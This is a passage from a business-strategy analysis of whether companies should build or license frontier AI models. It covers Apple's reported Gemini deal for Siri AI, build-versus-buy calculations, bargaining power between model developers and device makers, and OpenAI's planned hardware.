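
If the deployer keeps the same model in the second period, its experience divides the cost of adapting it by 1 + *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is first-period quality and *k* measures how much the deployer learns from use. If it switches, it loses that benefit but can still use whatever the first developer published, which divides the cost of adapting the new model by 1 + η₁. When the two models are otherwise equally open and cost the same, the deployer should stay if *kQ*₁ is at least η₁. The merged company has to stay even if *kQ*₁ is less than η₁.

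The results below follow from the values in the paper's illustrations: θ = 5, *c* = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. "Joint profit" covers the first developer and the deployer, and "users' benefit" is what people gain from using the product.

| Learning (*k*) | Joint profit, separate | Profit, merged | Users' benefit, separate | Users' benefit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
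| 0 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 103.8 | 39.1 |
| 0.10 | 43.4 | 41.0 | 103.8 | 71.1 |
| 0.15 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 103.8 | 92.9 |

The merger raises quality in the first period from 3.1 to 6.3. But with no learning, quality stays at 6.3 in the second period, while a separate deployer would have switched to the new model and reached 14.1. More learning narrows this gap. At these values, the merger raises profit once *k* exceeds about 0.12, but it doesn't help users until *k* exceeds about 0.17. Between those two values, the companies would want to merge even though their users would be worse off.

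A company can estimate how much it would lose by switching. The paper suggests comparing teams that have had different amounts of practice with the current model. If the experienced teams also adapt a rival's model more cheaply, much of their knowledge would still be useful after a change of supplier. In an extension of the analysis, the merged company can use the rival's model for part of its work, which makes any loss from merging smaller.

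The economic model leaves out the cost of research, which is the largest cost Apple would face, and takes the developers' AI models as given and about equally capable. It therefore can't be used to decide whether a company should spend billions of dollars a year on training. It also has only one deployer and two periods, and the deployer considers only its current profit when it decides how much to adapt. But the result does show that closer adaptation alone isn't enough reason to own a developer. If the rival's model were better as well as cheaper to adapt, the merged company would lose even more by being unable to switch.

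### What is it worth to wait?

A company that buys a frontier model now can still build its own later, without first committing money that it mostly couldn't recover. Teece advises innovators to let a design "float" until it is clear which kind of product will win in the market. The British company de Havilland brought its Comet jet into airline service in 1952, about six years before the Boeing 707, but it had committed to a flawed design and couldn't recover when Boeing's became the standard.

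Suppose that building a frontier model costs $60 billion over several years. There is a 40 percent chance that owning one will turn out to be essential, in which case it will be worth $150 billion. Otherwise it will be worth $20 billion. Building now has an expected profit of

0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 20 − 60 = $12 billion.

That is positive, so it may seem that the company should start at once. But suppose that it can license a model for a year and then learn whether it needs its own. It would build only if it did, and starting late might cost it $20 billion of the benefit. The expected profit from waiting, before the year's licence fee, is

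0.4 × (150 − 20 − 60) = $28 billion.

Waiting is worth $16 billion more because the company avoids spending $60 billion on something it doesn't need. Building immediately would be better only if the delay cost more than $60 billion.

Fear of competitors can make it worthless for a company to delay an investment. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht study an established company that doesn't know how much a challenger would have to spend on a patent. Even a small chance that the challenger will patent first pushes the established company to invest as soon as it would break even. Apple is under less pressure because it would still be allowed to train its own model after a competitor trained a good one.

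Waiting has drawbacks for Apple, however. Assembling a research team may take years, and computing capacity rented at short notice can cost much more than capacity reserved in advance. A year's delay would be a disaster for Anthropic. If revenue from its existing models halved every six months, only a quarter of it would remain after a year.

### A rule for deciding

These considerations fit into one comparison. A company should build if

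*G* + *L* + *I* > *C*.

*G* is the extra gross profit the company would earn each year because its own model was better than the one it could license, or better suited to its products. *L* is the licence fee it would save, *I* is the yearly value of not depending on a supplier, and *C* is the yearly cost of staying at the frontier. All four are measured relative to buying, so when a licensed model would provide most of the benefit of a better Siri, Apple can count only the rest in *G*.

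A reasonable starting figure for *C* is $20 billion. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, including researchers' pay, which is a little over $19 billion at a yearly rate. Apple could afford $20 billion, which is about 15 percent of its free cash flow. But to earn that much extra gross profit at a 48 percent margin, it would need about $42 billion of extra sales, or 9 percent of its revenue. If all the gain came from iPhones, at the 40 percent margin Apple earns on products, iPhone sales would have to rise by a fifth.

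The licence fee and the value of independence lower this target. Suppose a licence costs $2 billion a year, and there is a 5 percent chance each year of a dispute that leaves Apple without a good model and costs it $20 billion of gross profit. Avoiding that risk is worth $1 billion a year on average. *G* then has to be at least $17 billion, which requires about $35 billion of extra sales.

That still looks out of reach. The hypothetical gains from a better assistant listed earlier, from faster phone replacement to higher services spending, total $29.5 billion a year. If a licensed model delivered three-quarters of that, Apple's own model would add only about $7.4 billion more a year. Building would pay only if the licensed model delivered less than about 42 percent of the gains.

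The calculation is very different for a model developer. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion, and in the first half of the year it kept about 85 percent of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If it sold a competitor's model instead and kept 20 percent, it would give up 65 percent of its revenue, or about $44 billion a year, even if it lost no customers. This amount belongs under *L* in the rule, because Anthropic would in effect pay it to its supplier.

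| | Apple's size | Anthropic's size |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a better or better-fitted model (*G*) | $7.4 billion | not counted |
| Licence fee saved (*L*) | $2 billion | $44 billion |
| Independence (*I*) | $1 billion | not counted |
| Cost of staying at the frontier (*C*) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Yearly result of building | −$9.6 billion | +$24 billion |

Anthropic should build its own model even if it is no better than a competitor's. If it resold the competitor's model instead, it would lose customers, since the supplier could sell them the same model directly. Apple, by contrast, pays a relatively small fee for a model that is only one of many parts of its product.

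Whether building pays depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table varies them one at a time for a company of Apple's size and shows how much the company's own model would have to add to sales for building to break even.

| Change | Gross profit needed from the model (*G*) | Extra sales needed | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17 billion | $35 billion | 7% |
| Staying at the frontier costs $5 billion a year | $2 billion | $4 billion | 1% |
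| The licence costs $15 billion a year | $4 billion | $8 billion | 2% |
| A 20 percent yearly risk of losing $60 billion | $6 billion | $13 billion | 3% |
| Staying at the frontier costs $40 billion a year | $37 billion | $77 billion | 16% |

With *G* at $7.4 billion, building pays in the second, third and fourth rows. Much cheaper training, an expensive licence or a serious risk of losing access would each make building the better choice. The last row may be closer to the present than the first, because Anthropic's computing bill rose by about 80 percent in the third quarter. If Apple had to spend the money before knowing whether its model would reach the frontier, a 50 percent chance of failure would have the same effect as doubling the cost.

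Rising costs could eventually make reselling more profitable than building for Anthropic too. If development cost $40 billion a year, building would earn only $4 billion more than reselling in this example. If competition also cut the share of revenue that Anthropic keeps from 85 to 75 percent, the gain from building before development costs would fall to $37 billion, less than the $40 billion spent. Anthropic would then have to find a cheaper way to develop models, because a reseller would have little to offer that its supplier didn't.

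### Between building and buying

Licensing a model and adapting it costs far less than training a frontier model, and it lets the buyer concentrate on what makes its product different. Cursor, a coding product, combined models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. The experience a buyer gains with a model may make it harder to switch suppliers, though, as in the merger analysis. Buyers can limit this by keeping their tests, data and connections to other software usable with any model.

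Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and it pays when the company handles very many similar requests. If half of Siri's 2.5 billion daily requests went to servers, cutting the cost of each from 0.5 to 0.1 cents would save $1.8 billion a year. A $200 million distillation project would then pay for itself in about six weeks, or in nearly seven months if only a tenth of requests went to servers. The company needs the supplier's permission, because developers' standard terms usually forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. It also needs access to a better large model whenever it wants to train the small one to do something new, so distillation lowers its serving costs but leaves it dependent on a supplier.

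Open-weight models offer more independence, because the developer cannot take back weights that a company has already downloaded, and the company can adapt them and run them wherever it likes. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, although many may have few users. But the company has to accept a model that is some months behind the frontier, and it cannot count on getting the next version. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but it introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing that model's weights.

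Using several suppliers protects a company against losing any one of them, but the company then has to adapt and test more than one model. If keeping a second supplier ready costs $300 million a year and the main licence costs $2 billion, competition has to lower the licence fee by 15 percent to cover that. A smaller discount may be enough if the second supplier also prevents an interruption. The company can reduce the extra work by sending different kinds of request to different models, but then neither supplier may be ready to take over everything at short notice.

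A company can also buy a developer, as the data company Databricks did with MosaicML in 2023. This is quicker than assembling a research team, and the buyer may also gain paying customers. But the leading developers have become very expensive. Anthropic was briefly worth $2 trillion in November 2026, and buying it at that price would take nearly 15 years of Apple's free cash flow. Apple would also take on about $682 billion of compute commitments that Anthropic cannot easily cancel, and it would still have to pay for each new model. A smaller developer would cost less, but Apple would have to pay to bring it to the frontier.

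A minority stake is cheaper than a full purchase. Teece describes how IBM bought 15 percent of Rolm, a maker of business telephone systems, in 1983 and the rest a year later. IBM had also bought 12 percent of Intel in 1982, but he thought a full purchase was unlikely because the two companies' cultures didn't fit. A stake gives the buyer a share of the profit if its supplier becomes more valuable, which partly makes up for a higher licence fee. But at Anthropic's November price, $20 billion would have bought only 1 percent of the company, which wouldn't give Apple much say over Anthropic's prices or customers.

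## What did Apple buy from Google, and why did it not build its own?

Apple tried to build its own models first. In 2023 its engineers made an internal chatbot nicknamed Apple GPT, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. In June 2024 the company introduced Apple Intelligence, which ran on a small Apple model on the phone and a larger one on Apple's servers. Apple also previewed a Siri that would understand the user's personal context. According to MacRumors' *Apple Could Use ChatGPT or Claude to Power Siri* (2025), Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with the new Siri features and then failed to deliver them.

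OpenAI offered in 2024 to train models for Apple, but Apple still thought its own would be good enough, according to BGR, citing Bloomberg. Apple postponed the new Siri in March 2025 and explained in June that it had not met the company's quality standards. Some customers had lost patience by then, and *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) mentions a class action over the missing iPhone 16 features.

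### Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini

At the end of June 2025, Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025) reported that Apple had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to train versions of their models that could run on Apple's cloud. Claude did best in Apple's tests, according to BGR, and Apple's head of corporate development began talks with Anthropic. 9to5Mac (2025) quotes Bloomberg as saying that Apple was still actively developing "LLM Siri", a competing project that used its own models.

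Apple and Anthropic couldn't agree on a price. Mark Gurman, the Bloomberg reporter behind much of this account, said in an interview quoted by MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026) that Apple had been "going to rebuild Siri around Claude". He said Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling each year. If the first year had cost $3 billion, the third would have cost $12 billion, and the three years together $21 billion. In the earlier make-or-buy example, building is slightly cheaper for Apple than a licence at $12 billion a year.

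The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple's models because it wanted to develop its own devices. Apple also evaluated Google, and by November the two companies were finalising an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025). They announced it on 12 January 2026. In a two-paragraph joint statement, they said Apple chose Google's technology because it provides "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models.

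Apple remained an Anthropic customer for internal work. 9to5Mac quoted Gurman as saying that Apple's staff develop products using custom versions of Claude that run on Apple's own servers.

### What the companies have confirmed

Neither company has published the contract. Most of what the public knows about its terms comes from Bloomberg, the technology news site The Information, and a *Financial Times* report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features*.

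| Term | Confirmed by Apple or Google | Reported in the press | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing | About $1 billion a year | Bloomberg |
| Form | A "multi-year collaboration" on models and cloud technology | A cloud computing contract worth several billion dollars over time | *Financial Times*, quoted by Pixel Envy |
| Size of the largest model | Nothing | 1.2 trillion parameters | Bloomberg |
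| Use of Gemini to make smaller models | Apple refined four models with Gemini's outputs | Complete access to Gemini in Apple's own data centres, with the right to make smaller models from it | The Information |
| Exclusivity | Nothing | Apple may still use other suppliers | Kahn and Nolan |

The two reported prices are compatible, since $1 billion a year for five years comes to $5 billion. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management also estimated that the contract could be worth $5 billion to Google. Many other outlets have repeated the $1 billion figure, but they all trace it to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so their reports add no evidence.

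The type of contract affects what Apple gets for its money. With a licence, Apple would have to pay for computers separately. A cloud contract may cover both the model and the computers, and the bill may rise with use. At the illustrative cost used earlier, half a cent per request, $1 billion would pay for about 550 million server requests a day for a year, more than a fifth of all Siri requests. Only the hardest requests go to Google's data centres, so $1 billion could plausibly cover the computing as well as the model, at least at first.

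The 1.2 trillion parameters were about eight times the 150 billion that the press reported for Apple's own server model. The comparison is a poor guide to quality, because many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. The 1.2 trillion figure also may not describe the model that Apple released. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* links it to a version planned for spring 2026, with a more capable one to follow in iOS 27, the release that brought Siri AI.

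### How Siri AI handles a request

Apple (2026) presented Siri AI on 8 June. Craig Federighi, the company's software chief, told reporters the same day that Apple used neither the Gemini app nor any of the models Google deploys to its own customers. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* reports his explanation of what Apple uses instead.

The System Orchestrator, which is software on the phone, receives each request and decides when to contact a server. For the hotel example at the start, it would find the confirmation through Spotlight, an index of the user's own content, and use the App Toolbox to reach actions inside the calendar and messaging apps. Spotlight and the App Toolbox both stay on the device. Questions about current events draw on Apple's World Knowledge Service, which the company has built over many years, rather than on Google Search.

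| Model | Where it runs | Main uses | Google's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Phone, tablet or computer | General text and image tasks | Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Newer devices with more memory | Dictation, expressive voices | Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | General server requests | Gemini's outputs |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Creating and editing images | Gemini's outputs |
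| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning, tasks with several tools | Data centres, and an unspecified part in the model |

Core Advanced, the 20-billion-parameter model, is the most unusual because it loads only some of its parameters into working memory. If compression leaves half a byte per parameter, the whole model takes up 10 gigabytes. Apple requires only 12 gigabytes of working memory in the iPads and Macs that run it, so loading the whole model would leave almost no room for other apps. Large models often save computation by activating different groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. That would be too slow here, because the device would have to keep fetching experts from flash storage. Apple's model instead chooses a set of experts once for each prompt, loads them into working memory beside a shared core, and changes the selection only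 occasionally. Its 1 to 4 billion active parameters take up 0.5 to 2 gigabytes on the same assumption.

### How much of the model is Apple's?

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, worked on Gemini at Google before he joined Apple. He said Apple trained the first four models in the table on proprietary data and then refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", in the wording of MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain ‘none’ of Google’s Gemini Assistant* (2026). This is distillation, and his remark confirms the substance of The Information's earlier report.

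According to Apple's technical account of the models, it ran pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, on cloud TPUs, Google's own AI chips. All five models started from "a common initial foundation" before Apple specialised them. Apple then trained them on worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. Finally, Apple compressed each model to suit the chips it would run on.

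Apple doesn't explain where the common foundation came from. It may have trained one from scratch and used Gemini only as a teacher, which is the natural reading of Subramanya's remark. But the January statement said that Apple's models would be "based on" Gemini, and NVIDIA says that Apple and Google jointly built them using the technologies behind Gemini. Training from scratch with Gemini as a teacher seems more likely for the four smaller models. Cloud Pro is probably closer to Gemini, since Subramanya described its quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models" and left it out when he spoke of refining models with Gemini's outputs.

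Apple's evaluations compare the new models only with one another and with its older ones. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of text prompts, preferred the older model on 8.7 percent, and had no preference on the rest. Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by about another 10 percent. Most of the measured improvement on text therefore came from a model that runs on Apple's own servers. Cloud Pro is meant mainly for long tasks with many steps, which ordinary prompts don't test well, so its advantage may be larger on those tasks.

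### Who can read a request?

Apple promises that nobody can read a user's request on a server, which is harder to guarantee in Google's data centres than in its own. The owner of a data centre normally controls the lowest layers of software on its machines and could use them to read the memory of a customer's program. Confidential computing prevents this by having the chips isolate the program.

*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several checks that Apple adds. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak data if someone tampered with them, security hardware from at least two independent vendors must verify the software. Encryption keys are kept in a separate virtual machine that takes no outside input. Apple also publishes the server software so researchers can look for flaws.

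Some of these protections weren't in place in June, and Apple said it would phase them in over the summer. As far as the reports show, Apple pays Google but doesn't give it users' data.

### What people think of Siri AI

Early reviewers mostly liked the new Siri. Bhutani called it imperfect but "off to a solid start" (*I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, 2026). After about a month with test versions, Christoffel was delighted (*iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, 2026), and Viticci expected it to be a massive success (*Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, 2026). Smith found it "practical but plain" (*iOS 27 preview*, 2026).

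Opinions have been more mixed since the public release in September. In *Siri is broken*, the blogger davep (2026) described setting timers and reminders from a watch almost instantly with the old Siri, while with the new one the same requests took around 20 seconds or, more often, failed. In November, *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) reported similar trouble with lists and smart-home commands, and *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) described it as better than the old Siri but still full of inconsistent bugs.

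*Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) describes one user's mixed results with Siri. When she asked whether she had ever donated to a particular app, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 within a second or two. But it has become "very hit or miss" at the various small jobs she relies on it for during her walks.

These are individual stories, and people are more likely to write about an assistant that annoys them. Still, several complaints are about simple tasks that the old Siri could do. A more capable model from Google wouldn't necessarily fix those, because setting a timer depends more on how quickly and reliably Apple's software passes the request along. Demand seems healthy. Apple added more languages on 26 October, and by 6 November it was using its waiting list only at busy times, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026).

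### Why didn't Apple build it alone?

The agreement saves Apple a lot of money. iClarified's *Apple Avoids AI Infrastructure Arms Race With Multi-Billion Dollar Google Deal* (2026) relays the *Financial Times*' view that Apple has avoided the hundreds of billions of dollars its competitors are spending on data centres and training. Apple reportedly pays $1 billion a year, about 2 percent of its research budget. But saving money can't have been the plan all along. If Apple had always intended to buy a model, it would have had little reason to turn down OpenAI in 2024, and it would not have advertised features its own models couldn't yet support.

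There is much better evidence that Apple tried to build its own model and failed. Besides the missed deadlines, there are independent tests of its earlier server model. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports noticeably lower scores on standard benchmarks than Apple had published, using prompts with five worked examples. A different prompting method gave results close to Apple's, so the company's figures may have been fair. Either way, the model was far behind the leading ones, especially on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many subjects.

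Siri had problems beyond its model. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri during the delays, said that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Apple would have had to do much of that work whichever model it used.

Apple also lost researchers, though probably too late to explain the original failure. TBPN Digest's *Apple weighs outsourcing Siri to Anthropic or OpenAI in major strategic reversal* (2025), a summary of a podcast, says that Apple's model team of about 100 people was losing members to Meta and OpenAI, which offered 10 to 40 times the pay. Neowin's *Siri may soon rely on OpenAI or Anthropic* adds, citing Bloomberg, that the engineers felt blamed for Apple's AI problems and that some had hinted they might leave. These reports date from the summer of 2025, after Apple had postponed Siri. The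 departures would have made it harder for Apple to catch up, and talk of an outside supplier gave people another reason to leave.

Apple could have afforded to keep them, since the $1 billion a year it reportedly pays Google would have covered $10 million a year for each of the 100 people. But salaries would have been only part of the cost, because frontier researchers also need enormous amounts of computing. A team of 100 was small for a company of Apple's size. Apple tried to build a good model cheaply and failed, so saving money and failing are parts of the same explanation.

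Apple's privacy rule may have held it back a little. It doesn't train on its users' private data or on their interactions with its products, so it can't learn directly from billions of Siri requests. But the same rule applied to the 2026 models, which graders much preferred to the old ones. Gemini's outputs may have helped make up for the missing data, since they could reflect what Google has learned from its own users.

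Privacy seems to have had more influence on the choice of supplier. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at Cambridge, suggested to Kahn and Nolan that Google could offer better privacy guarantees than OpenAI or Anthropic because it owns its cloud. He also thought Apple might be struggling to fit a good enough model onto a phone, where power and heat are limited, and that the deal gave it time to solve this.

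A shortage of suitable computers explains why the most capable model runs in Google's cloud. TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* quotes Subramanya saying Apple needed "the latest technology from NVIDIA" for models like Cloud Pro. The waiting list also fits with limited capacity, though companies often release new products gradually for other reasons. But a shortage of data centres needn't have stopped Apple from training a model. It already rents TPUs to train models, and Anthropic and OpenAI trained frontier models on rented machines. Apple could have reserved much more capacity in 2023 or 2024 if it had wanted to.

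Apple probably looked for a supplier because its own models weren't good enough, and price was then probably a major reason it chose Google over Anthropic. The low price also makes it sensible for Apple to keep buying now, whatever it originally intended.

### The agent Apple is developing

Apple still makes models, and its researchers developed the method that lets its largest on-device model run on a phone. Kahn and Nolan point out that Apple has learned from partners before, as with chips, and later brought the work in-house. But in web search it has relied on Google for many years and done well.

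Apple's next big project is an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes job listings that Apple posted in November. Apple wants the agent to browse the web, write and debug code, and operate apps "the way a capable person does". The agent could also divide a job among specialised subagents. Siri AI is more limited, although the iOS 27.3 update prepares it to book a car or a restaurant table through other companies' apps.

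Apple hopes to release the agent as early as the end of 2027, but development is at an early stage. John Ternus, the chief executive, has been pressing Federighi to move faster on AI. Anthropic's shares fell by more than 3 percent in late trading on the news, and Meta's fell by nearly 2 percent.

The project is good evidence that Apple wants to own the agent its customers use, but only weak evidence that it plans to train a frontier model. An agent needs a model to plan each step, and Apple could use Cloud Pro or a later version of Gemini for that. Large orders for training computers would be stronger evidence that Apple intends to replace Google.

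Meanwhile, Apple is making it harder for other companies' agents to control its computers. In a test version of macOS 27.3, the Mac's next update, users have to go through 14 steps to let ChatGPT control their computer, up from four. Apple says the new warnings protect its customers, while some AI companies and users think it is trying to slow down competitors.

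## Who has the stronger bargaining position, the model developer or the device maker?

The price of a model depends largely on how much better it is than the next best model the buyer could get. Suppose the best model is worth $10 billion a year to a device maker, the second best is worth $9 billion, and either would cost its developer $2 billion a year to supply. If the second developer offers its model at cost, the device maker gains $7 billion a year. The developer of the best model must leave the device maker at least as well off, so it can charge at most $3 billion a year, which is $1 billion above cost.

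Each side's outside option is what it would get without a deal. Here the device maker's outside option is the second-best model. If that model's developer withdrew and the third-best model were worth only $6 billion, the developer of the best model could charge up to $6 billion for the same product.

The device maker's position also gets worse once it has adapted its software to one model. If switching would then cost $3 billion, the best developer can charge up to $6 billion at renewal, which is $4 billion above cost. This is hold-up, in which one side demands better terms because the other has invested in the relationship and cannot easily leave.

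A device maker that expects this can demand a discount in advance. The second developer would also gain leverage over the device maker by winning the first contract. At renewal it could charge $4 billion, since the device maker would have to spend $3 billion to switch to a model only $1 billion better. That price is $2 billion above cost, so the second developer would be willing to supply the first year for nothing, and the best developer has to match that offer.

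| | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price if switching is free | $3 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Highest price if switching costs $3 billion | zero | $6 billion | $6 billion |

The device maker pays the same in total if it estimated the switching cost correctly and the developers competed before it signed. If it underestimated the cost, it pays more than it expected. A very low first price can therefore signal strong competition or a supplier that expects to raise the price later.

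### Does Google have a hold over Apple?

Apple chose Google at a reported $1 billion a year. If Anthropic's price was $3 billion, Apple saved about $2 billion in the first year. Claude had reportedly done best in Apple's tests, but Apple presumably thought Claude's advantage was worth less than $2 billion. The comparison is rough because Google also offered data centres and the right to make smaller models from Gemini.

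Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, warned in June that Apple risks relying too much on Google, a competitor, and giving it leverage. An opinion piece in the Star-Telegram calls Apple's deal with Google a smart trade at $1 billion, but raises concerns about what would happen if the relationship deteriorated. Drecksler (2026), in *Apple’s AI upgrade leans on Google’s Gemini, chips, and cloud*, points out that Apple relies on Google for models, chips and data centres, so if it found a new supplier for one of these, it would still rely on Google for the others.

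Apple had spare servers when it turned to Google's data centres. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026), citing The Information, reported in March that Apple was using only about 10 percent of its Private Cloud Compute capacity on average and that some of its AI servers were still in warehouses. Apple may have expected the new Siri to use up the spare capacity quickly, but it also needed different machines for its largest model. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected Apple to begin mass production of its own AI server chips in the second half of 2026, according to iClarified (2026). Those chips could make Apple less dependent on Google's data centres, but it would still need a model to run on them.

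If Google ended the agreement, Apple could probably keep running its four smaller models, because they run on its own hardware. But it would lose its hosting for Cloud Pro, and perhaps the right to use that model, and it could no longer use Gemini to train its next models. Google could therefore do little harm to everyday Siri requests at first, but Siri would fall behind within months unless Apple found another supplier.

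9to5Mac disagrees with Olson, arguing that owning the platform lets Apple "play a different game" from other AI companies. Apple controls how Siri looks and what it can do on the phone, so it could change the model without users having to install or learn anything. Google also earns a lot from Apple's users. In 2022 it paid Apple $20 billion, which was 36 percent of the advertising revenue from Safari searches. That puts the revenue at about $56 billion, of which Google kept about $36 billion before its own costs. Google therefore has good reason to avoid a dispute over a $1 billion contract.

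However, Apple's freedom to switch is only useful if it has a good alternative. It helped little in web search, as Madhavi Singh, a competition-law scholar at Yale, describes in Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (2026). Microsoft offered Apple all the revenue from its Bing search engine, and Apple still concluded that no price would justify leaving Google.

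Apple has the stronger bargaining position for now because the market for models is competitive. It was ready to rebuild Siri around Claude, and open-weight models are only a few months behind the leaders. Apple would lose much of that advantage if Google pulled well ahead of its rivals, or if the other leading developers followed OpenAI in refusing to supply it.

### What Google gained and OpenAI gave up

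A developer may accept less than its cost if a contract brings benefits besides money. Suppose that supplying the device maker in the first example would give the best developer reputation and access to users worth an extra $1.5 billion a year. It would then supply the model for as little as $500 million. If the second developer would gain the same benefits, it would also offer its model for $500 million, and the most the best developer could charge would fall from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. Competition between developers therefore passes much of the value of these benefits to the device maker.

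The deal clearly helped Google's reputation. An analyst quoted in Liedtke (2026) called it a "major validation moment for Google". Apple had tested several companies' models before choosing, so other businesses could treat its decision as evidence of Gemini's quality. Fortune (2026) suggested that the deal might eventually lead Apple to preinstall the Gemini app on iPhones, which would be worth far more to Google than the licence fee.

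Google gets much less data from Siri than it would from its own app. If Apple's privacy protections work, Google can't use people's Siri requests to improve Gemini or to choose advertisements.

Google also kept OpenAI from getting the position. Google already supplies much of the technology in Samsung's Galaxy AI, according to RTÉ's *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri*, so it now helps power the built-in AI on phones from the two best-known brands. Elon Musk called this an "unreasonable concentration of power for Google", the marketing news site PPC Land reports. He owns a competing developer, so he isn't neutral.

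OpenAI had supplied ChatGPT as an addition to Siri since Apple announced their partnership in 2024. OpenAI lost less than CRN Asia's *Why did Apple ditch OpenAI for Google* suggests. The article calls the loss of default integration on more than two billion devices a significant setback, but many of those devices are too old for Apple's AI features and their owners can still install ChatGPT. A $1 billion contract would also have added less than 2 percent to OpenAI's annualised revenue of around $55 billion.

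But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hoped for much more from Apple. According to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, he thought OpenAI might earn billions of dollars and replace Google as Apple's search partner. People would then have seen and used ChatGPT itself. Google instead agreed to supply technology for a product under Apple's name. OpenAI reportedly declined that role because it was planning its own devices.

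### OpenAI's attempt to own the device

OpenAI's hardware project began in earnest in 2025, when it announced it would buy io, a company founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion (TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026)). The first product is a smart speaker without a screen. It has a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026). The speaker will also learn about its users and their surroundings, according to The Information, as cited in MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). OpenAI was also developing a lamp and considering glasses.

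The Information reported in February that OpenAI planned to release the speaker in early 2027. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a "family of devices" was "coming soon" but gave no date (Gangwar, 2026, *Not just one*). By August, the expected price was above $300 and a 2027 launch was still possible, according to Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*, which also mentions a legal dispute with Apple.

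If OpenAI sold the speaker for $300 and made the 40 percent margin Apple makes on its products, it would earn $120 on each one. It would have to sell about 54 million to recover the price of io. But a speaker could also bring in subscribers. If each buyer took out a new $20-a-month subscription, kept it for two years and cost $40 a year to serve, OpenAI would earn another $400 per buyer and would need only 12.5 million buyers. This calculation leaves out development and marketing costs, and many early buyers would probably already be paying for ChatGPT.

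A speaker can't replace a phone for tasks like the hotel request at the start. With the user's permission, OpenAI could reach her email and calendar over the internet, but Apple controls access to the messages and apps on her iPhone. The speaker would give OpenAI a microphone and a camera that no other company controls, mostly for use at home. This is a modest outside option, but it could be enough to get OpenAI better terms from phone makers that want ChatGPT.

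Anthropic needs a device less because it mainly sells to businesses. Even if it had sold all its subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026 through the App Store at the full 30 percent rate, Apple's commission would have been about $2.1 billion, or 6 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The real amount must be much smaller, since people can subscribe on Anthropic's website and many plans are for companies.

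### Charging and restricting outside agents

Device makers can profit from other companies' AI in more ways than taking a commission on subscriptions. Agents need permission to read the screen, open apps and press buttons, and whoever makes the operating system decides how they get it. A device maker could charge for that permission, reserve it for its own assistant, or make it tedious to grant, as Apple does on the Mac, where granting it to ChatGPT takes 14 steps.

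The highest fee a device maker can charge an agent's developer for access to customers' other apps follows from the same reasoning as the licence price. Suppose the developer sells subscriptions on its own website for $240 a year and spends $40 a year serving each customer, which leaves $200. If half the customers would cancel without this access, it is worth an average of $100 a year per customer, and the developer would be better off without it at any higher fee. The limit is lower if the agent can do most of its work on websites, because fewer customers would cancel.

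Charging that much could also make the phone less attractive. Twenty million customers at $100 each would bring in $2 billion a year, about as much gross profit as Apple would lose if 1 percent of its customers left. A device maker with a poor assistant of its own should be especially careful, because outside agents may be keeping its customers from switching phones. Apple depended on such apps while it rebuilt Siri, but now that Siri AI is available, it can be stricter with less risk.

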